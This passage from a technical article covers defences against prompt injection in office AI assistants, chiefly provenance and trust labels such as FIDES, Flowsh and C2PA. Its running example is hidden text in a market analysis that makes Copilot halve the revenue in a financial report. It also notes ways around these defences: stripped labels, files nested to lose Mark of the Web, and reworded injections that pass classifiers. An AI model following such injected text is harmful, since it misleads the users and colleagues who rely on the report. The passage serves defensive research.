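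If a label is too strict, the software blocks a harmless action or asks for an unnecessary approval, and someone will probably notice. An injected action that passes because a label is too lenient leaves no sign that anything is wrong, so the default label matters a great deal. Microsoft wrote in its May 2026 post that an unlabelled tool would count as trusted and public, while its documentation gives the default for unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. The documented default is safer against injections, but if a developer forgot to label a payroll tool, its output would still count as public.

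GitHub's Agentic Workflows use agents to carry out routine jobs on software projects, and label content by its author's relationship to the project. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a scale from "merged", for changes that the project has accepted, down to "blocked". The software removes anything below a chosen level before the agent can read it. GitHub acknowledges that if an attacker took over a maintainer's account, the attacker's comments would still count as approved.

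### Raising a label

Joins can only make labels stricter, so the context tends to become untrusted during a long task. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to relabel untrusted data as trusted.

Kolluri and colleagues added endorsement to FIDES in a system named Prudentia, whose planning model is also given the labels and policies in advance. If an email contains ten jobs for the assistant that each need a trusted context, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals or endorsements and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

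On a second benchmark, in which agents used a web browser, injections diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and website. They never diverted Prudentia, and it never had to ask for approval. But the user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, so Prudentia never needed to read the untrusted text.

Endorsement gives the user fewer decisions, but each one carries more risk. An approval request shows her one action, whereas an endorsement covers a whole email and everything the assistant does because of it. If the email contains hidden text, she may endorse instructions she has never seen. Kolluri and colleagues assume in their tests that users would catch malicious actions, and leave the design of the approval screen to later work. At a minimum, the screen would need to show her the plain text that the model will read.

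Prudentia does not let users remove confidentiality restrictions in the same wholesale way. Whether sharing something is acceptable depends on the situation, so users decide on each action separately.

On GitHub, a maintainer can endorse a single comment or bug report by tagging it, or by giving it a thumbs-up if the project has enabled that option. According to GitHub's documentation, a rejection tag overrides an approval tag on the same item.

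Costa and colleagues mention that a program could also raise a document's label after an injection classifier finds nothing wrong with it, but they warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee. If the classifier missed a reworded injection, the document would become trusted, and every later deterministic check would let it through. Constrained queries are a sounder way for software to relax a rule, because they limit what an answer can contain even when an injection has manipulated the model reading the document.

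### Use in Microsoft's products

In July 2025, Microsoft still listed FIDES as foundational research, separately from its deployed defences. On May 20, 2026, it released FIDES as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES is off by default, and Microsoft calls it experimental. At first it worked only with Python.

Microsoft and GitHub also added an experimental version to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding assistant, though it doesn't yet cover every tool. Microsoft has published a prototype for Microsoft 365 that labels data from some of the tools agents use to access email and Teams chats. GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows, a separate system that takes a similar approach, is the closest to protection by default because it applies automatically to public projects. It tracks confidential data but does not yet stop leaks.

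None of these announcements mentions Copilot for Word. Microsoft's advice also suggests that FIDES would be an awkward fit there. Microsoft tells developers they can skip FIDES if their agent has no privileged tools, because then "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action." In the Word attack, the wrong answer is a financial report with halved revenue, and people may act on it. An untrusted label could at least warn the report's readers and the next assistant, if it stayed with the file.

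## What tracking the origin of text in office documents would require

An "untrusted" label on the employee's financial report would protect her colleagues only if it was still there when their assistants read the file. According to TechRadar, Måløy suggests that AI-generated documents carry metadata recording their source material and the model's edits, which would be a first step. Investigators could use this metadata to trace an injection afterwards, but it wouldn't prevent one. A label that could stop an injection would have to do much more, and the existing mechanisms in Windows and Office each meet only some of the requirements.

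### A record for investigators

With Måløy's metadata, the employee's report would list the market analysis and the company's accounts as its sources. If a colleague found hidden text in a report based on hers, security staff could follow the source lists back to the analysis. They could then search the company's files for every other document that lists it as a source.

Part of this record already exists outside the documents. A Microsoft tool shows administrators which files Copilot referenced in its responses. Customers can keep the audit logs for up to 180 days on the standard plan or a year on the premium one, with an option to extend this to ten years. If nobody reused a carrier for eight months, the standard plan's log of its creation would already be gone. The log also isn't included when someone emails the report to another company, though metadata inside the file can be.

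The record of edits would add less. Word's version history can already show changes to an existing report, and for a new report the record would show only that Copilot wrote "4 million".

The *Final Report Draft* from a group at W3C, the web's main standards body, defines provenance as a record of the entities and processes that influenced something, and says that people often conflate provenance with trust. A complete and accurate list of sources can include a malicious file without showing that it is malicious.

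### From a record to a rule

To prevent harm, software has to act on the record before the assistant uses the document. For that, the record needs to label passages as well as files. If two paragraphs of the employee's report rely on the market analysis and eighteen on the accounts, a colleague who needs only the accounts should be able to use those eighteen without getting a warning about the other two.

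The labels also have to survive ordinary office work. People save reports under new names, paste paragraphs into emails, export documents as PDFs and send them to customers. Each step may involve a different program, and the label is lost if any one of them fails to preserve it.

Nobody should be able to forge a label or remove it unnoticed. A digital signature can expose a forgery, but a file whose label has been stripped looks just like a file that never had one. The simplest answer is to treat every unlabelled file as untrusted, so that an attacker gains nothing by removing a label, but this would make most of a company's archive untrusted on the first day.

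Signatures alone have another weakness, which *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes for assistants with long-term memory. If an assistant summarises a malicious web page and signs the summary, the genuine signature shows who wrote the summary but not what it was based on. The paper's system therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. In tests with scripted attacks and no live model, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and adding the record of influences stopped all three.

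Generated text must inherit the labels of its sources. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) states that a summary may preserve information but "must not upgrade the authority of the source." The join rule in FIDES has the same effect, and *ClawMMU* (2026) traces the idea to an integrity policy from 1977. Searching for copied wording can't replace label inheritance because, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, models paraphrase and combine what they read.

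Finally, ordinary code outside the model has to enforce a rule based on the label. A note in the prompt saying that a passage is untrusted would be another form of spotlighting. The rule could keep untrusted passages out of Copilot's context when it drafts financial reports, or require someone to approve a labelled report before it becomes a source for another.

### What Windows and Office already have

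Three existing mechanisms meet some of these requirements.

| Mechanism | What it records | Passes to a new Copilot draft? | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark of the Web | The file came from an untrusted source, such as the internet | No | Office opens the file read-only |
| Purview sensitivity label | How confidential the content is | Yes, but only the highest-priority label | Can limit access, summarising and copying |
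| C2PA content credentials | How someone made the file, with a signature | The standard can list sources | Checks that the record is valid |

The Mark of the Web is the closest existing feature to an integrity label. When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, the browser or Outlook adds metadata about its origin (Stevens, 2025, *Mark of the Web*). Office then opens the file in Protected View, where the user can read it but must enable editing to change it (Microsoft, *Protected View*).

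Enabling editing doesn't remove the mark. NCC Group's *How Microsoft Office knows a document came from the internet* reports that Office stores the user's decision to trust the file separately, in the Windows registry. A system that tracks document provenance should also store trust decisions separately from origin, because a person's decision to trust the market analysis doesn't change where it came from.

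But Protected View applies when someone opens a file in Office, while Copilot can find and read a stored file that nobody has opened. The mark is also easy to lose. It works only if every program that saves a downloaded file writes the mark and every program that opens the file checks for it (text/plain, *Mark-of-the-Web*, 2022). Windows keeps the mark in a separate data stream on the disk, so a file loses it when copied to storage that doesn't support such streams. Attackers have also kept the mark off documents by putting them inside other files (Stevens, *ISO Files With Office Maldocs & Protected View*, 2022). The employee's report never gets a mark, because Copilot created it and nobody downloaded it.

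Sensitivity labels pass to new documents. In Microsoft's example, Copilot drafts a proposal from a financial analysis labelled Highly Confidential and a competitive brief labelled Confidential, and the proposal becomes Highly Confidential. Microsoft says that if Copilot can't apply the inherited label, for instance because the destination file is read-only, Copilot won't add the text. Document provenance needs a similar rule that blocks text when its label is missing.

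But these labels measure secrecy, and a market analysis from a public website isn't secret. A company could create a label called "Untrusted" and let Copilot pass it on, but a draft gets only the label with the highest priority. Suppose Copilot drafts a report from accounts labeled Highly Confidential and a market analysis labeled Untrusted. If Untrusted ranks lower, the report is labeled only Highly Confidential, and readers aren't warned about the untrusted source. If Untrusted ranks higher, the report loses the label that restricted who could read the accounts. FIDES avoids this by using separate labels for secrecy and trust.

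Inheritance also has gaps. Copilot can't read labels that another organisation applied, so it would miss a warning label even from an honest supplier. It doesn't recognise the labels that protect Teams chats either, and a label on a whole SharePoint site doesn't pass to the files in it.

### Signed credentials and AI markers

C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's creation and edits, could hold much of what Måløy asks for. A C2PA software library, docs.rs' *c2pa 0.84.0*, includes a category for any source that a computational process used to create or modify a file, which fits the market analysis. If a file format has no room for the record, C2PA allows software to keep it in a separate repository.

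According to PyPI's *c2pa zip*, the record in a Word document is a single entry in the file package, so it travels with the file but not with a paragraph pasted elsewhere. For plain text, PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes a record made of invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. A safeguard that removed all invisible characters before an assistant read the text would also delete this record.

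Microsoft has begun to use C2PA in Office, mainly to show that AI was involved. Microsoft (2026) says that Word, Excel and PowerPoint files created in the Copilot app can carry content credentials, but the current standard doesn't support editing and co-authoring in Office, so the credentials may be lost when people edit the file. Microsoft also adds a watermark to the generated text and a second marker that stays with the document through editing. These markers help with transparency rules such as those in the EU's AI Act, but they don't record who wrote each part, and converting a file to another format can remove them.

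Even a perfect credential wouldn't establish whether a document's sources should be trusted. C2PA's *Content Credentials* says the standard should check that a provenance record is valid and free from tampering, without judging whether the provenance is "good" or "bad". If Copilot signed the employee's report with the hidden instructions inside, the signature would be valid. The paper also encourages software makers to let creators control whether to include certain provenance data. That makes sense for a photographer who wants to keep a location private, but a security rule can't rely on a list of sources if someone may have left one out.

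### Labels that stay with a file

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a system for AI agents, comes closer to the full set of requirements. It extends the FIDES approach to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program.

While a command runs, Flowsh records which files the command opens and which servers it contacts, and combines their labels. Flowsh holds any changes to files in a separate layer. When the command finishes, Flowsh checks the combined label against a policy, then either saves the changes or asks the user. It stores the label with each saved file, so the label persists across restarts and sessions. The agent's commands can't alter the label, though other programs on the computer can. In one suggested configuration, a file without a label counts as untrusted.

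The researchers tested Flowsh on 17 office-style tasks, such as managing email and finding related research, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the model. When a simulated user answered every approval request correctly, the agent with Flowsh completed 88.2% of task runs and made 1.2 requests per completed task. An agent in a permissive sandbox, which had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe, completed 96.1% but made 6.7 requests per completed task. With nobody to approve requests, Flowsh's completion rate fell to 58.8%. None of 40 attack runs succeeded in that setting, even though the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output once the injected text reached the model.

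Tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data were the hardest. Flowsh completed 77.8% of these runs with approvals and 22.2% without. The employee's report is such a task, since it combines an outside analysis with internal accounts. With approvals, completed office tasks also took 25% longer and used 55% more tokens than in the permissive sandbox.

The attacks in the test overwrote protected files or leaked data. Flowsh would probably let the Word attack through, because its policy allowed an agent to save untrusted material in its working folder, where a draft report would normally go. But the report would be labeled untrusted, and the colleague's assistant would find the label before using the file, which is an improvement over an ordinary Word document. However, Flowsh runs on Linux and gives each file one label for all its contents.

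### When almost every file is untrusted

File-level labels can spread until they are useless. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of a company's files are untrusted and each Copilot draft uses five files chosen at random. A draft avoids the label only if all five files are trusted, so the share of drafts that inherit it is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If the next drafts use only those drafts as sources, the share becomes

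$$1 - (0.9^5)^5 = 1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

Few companies write reports only from other Copilot reports. But even if half the sources in the second round came from the original files, about 77% of the new drafts would inherit the label.

These labels are all correct, because untrusted text could have influenced each draft, but most of the drafts may be harmless. A warning on 93% of files would barely help an employee identify the harmful ones. A rule that kept Copilot from using labeled files would leave it with very little to read, so the company would probably turn the rule off.

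*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion" and describes the passage of labels through language models as an open problem. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label explosion in teams of agents that pass labelled data to one another. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents and letting agents communicate directly instead of through intermediaries each slowed the spread. Even the best arrangement didn't stop it, and the researchers conclude that such systems also need a safe way to relax labels. The simulation used no language model, but the conclusion should apply to documents too, because any label that can only spread will accumulate. In an office, keeping drafts based on outside files in their own folder would slow the buildup but wouldn't reverse it.

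### Labelling passages

Passage-level labels spread more slowly. Suppose 10% of passages are untrusted and each new paragraph draws on one passage chosen at random. Then 10% of the new paragraphs inherit the label, and the share is still 10% in the next round. If each paragraph draws on two passages, the share rises to 19% in the first round and 34% in the second.

The hard part is determining which source passages influenced a generated paragraph, because Copilot reads all its sources in one context. In the Word attack, text in the market analysis caused Copilot to change figures that came from the accounts. A label based on the paragraph's subject or cited source would mark the halved revenue figure as trusted.

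Software could estimate the influence instead. *GIF* (2026) measures how strongly small changes in the model's representation of each stretch of input would change the output. This can identify the passages that affect the output most, but a label based on an estimate is a probabilistic control. Small errors can also add up over several documents. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the estimated influence was 0.9 at the first step and fell by 30% at each later one. A system that ignored any influence below 0.3 would lose the untrusted label at the fifth step, where the estimate is about 0.22. Lowering the threshold would keep the label for longer but bring back some of the over-labelling.

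A more reliable method is to give the model only the passages it needs for each section, much like the separate processing of files that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest. If Copilot wrote a section from the accounts alone, that section's label would then be certain. Costa and colleagues mention a related approach, in which software works out which inputs influenced an answer and has the model write it again from those alone. Both methods need more model calls, and they suit reports with separate sections better than reports that connect all the material.

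### Approval, and figures the model never handles

Someone must also be able to remove a label after checking a document. In *ClawMMU*, only the owner can raise the authority of stored data. A company could give this power to the person responsible for a report, who would read its plain text, compare the figures with the accounts and approve that exact version. Any later edit that drew on an untrusted source would restore the label.

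In the illustration, 41 of the first 100 drafts would need this check. If reviewers cleared all of them correctly, the next round would start from trusted files instead of reaching 93%. But reviewers would have to stay careful throughout. Kim and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users approve roughly 93% of the permission requests in its coding assistant and pay less attention as requests accumulate. The declining attention is a bigger problem than the high approval rate, since most requests are presumably harmless but a single wrong approval gives a carrier document a trusted label. If a company can't check everything, it should check templates and standard reports first.

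The most important figures don't need to pass through the model. The model could write a sentence with a placeholder for the revenue, and ordinary code could fill it in from the accounts, much as a parameterised query has a placeholder for a customer's name. Hidden instructions in the market analysis then couldn't halve the number. The code could also reject any figure that the model typed itself.

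The model could still put the placeholder for costs where revenue belongs, or write that a good year was disappointing. Someone also has to specify in advance where each figure comes from, which is reasonable for a quarterly report that uses the same half-dozen figures every time but tedious for a one-off memo.

### Checks that don't need labels

Some simpler controls could help before any of this exists. For example, Word could compare the text visible on the page with the text that Copilot is about to read, and show the user only the difference. The user would then see hidden instructions without exporting the file. Like any check for hidden text, this one would also flag some harmless files, and users who see the warning every day may start to dismiss it. It would also interrupt Copilot whenever Copilot selected a file with hidden text on its own.

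Software could compare the numbers in a draft with their sources. It would flag a revenue figure of 4 million if the accounts showed 8 million. It would have to check the accounts themselves, because finding 4 million in the market analysis would not confirm the revenue figure. Rounded figures, totals and percentages would cause false alarms unless the software could repeat the calculations.

Companies can also limit which files Copilot finds automatically. Microsoft's Restricted SharePoint Search narrows the sites that Copilot may draw on, and a data loss prevention policy can stop it from summarising files with a chosen label, though it may still link to them. If a company put such a label on every incoming file, the market analysis would stay out of the employee's draft, but she would have to read and summarise it herself. The search limit would disrupt work less but leave more gaps, because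 Copilot could still read a carrier stored on a permitted site or any document the user has open, even one on a USB stick. It would also make Copilot overlook some useful files.
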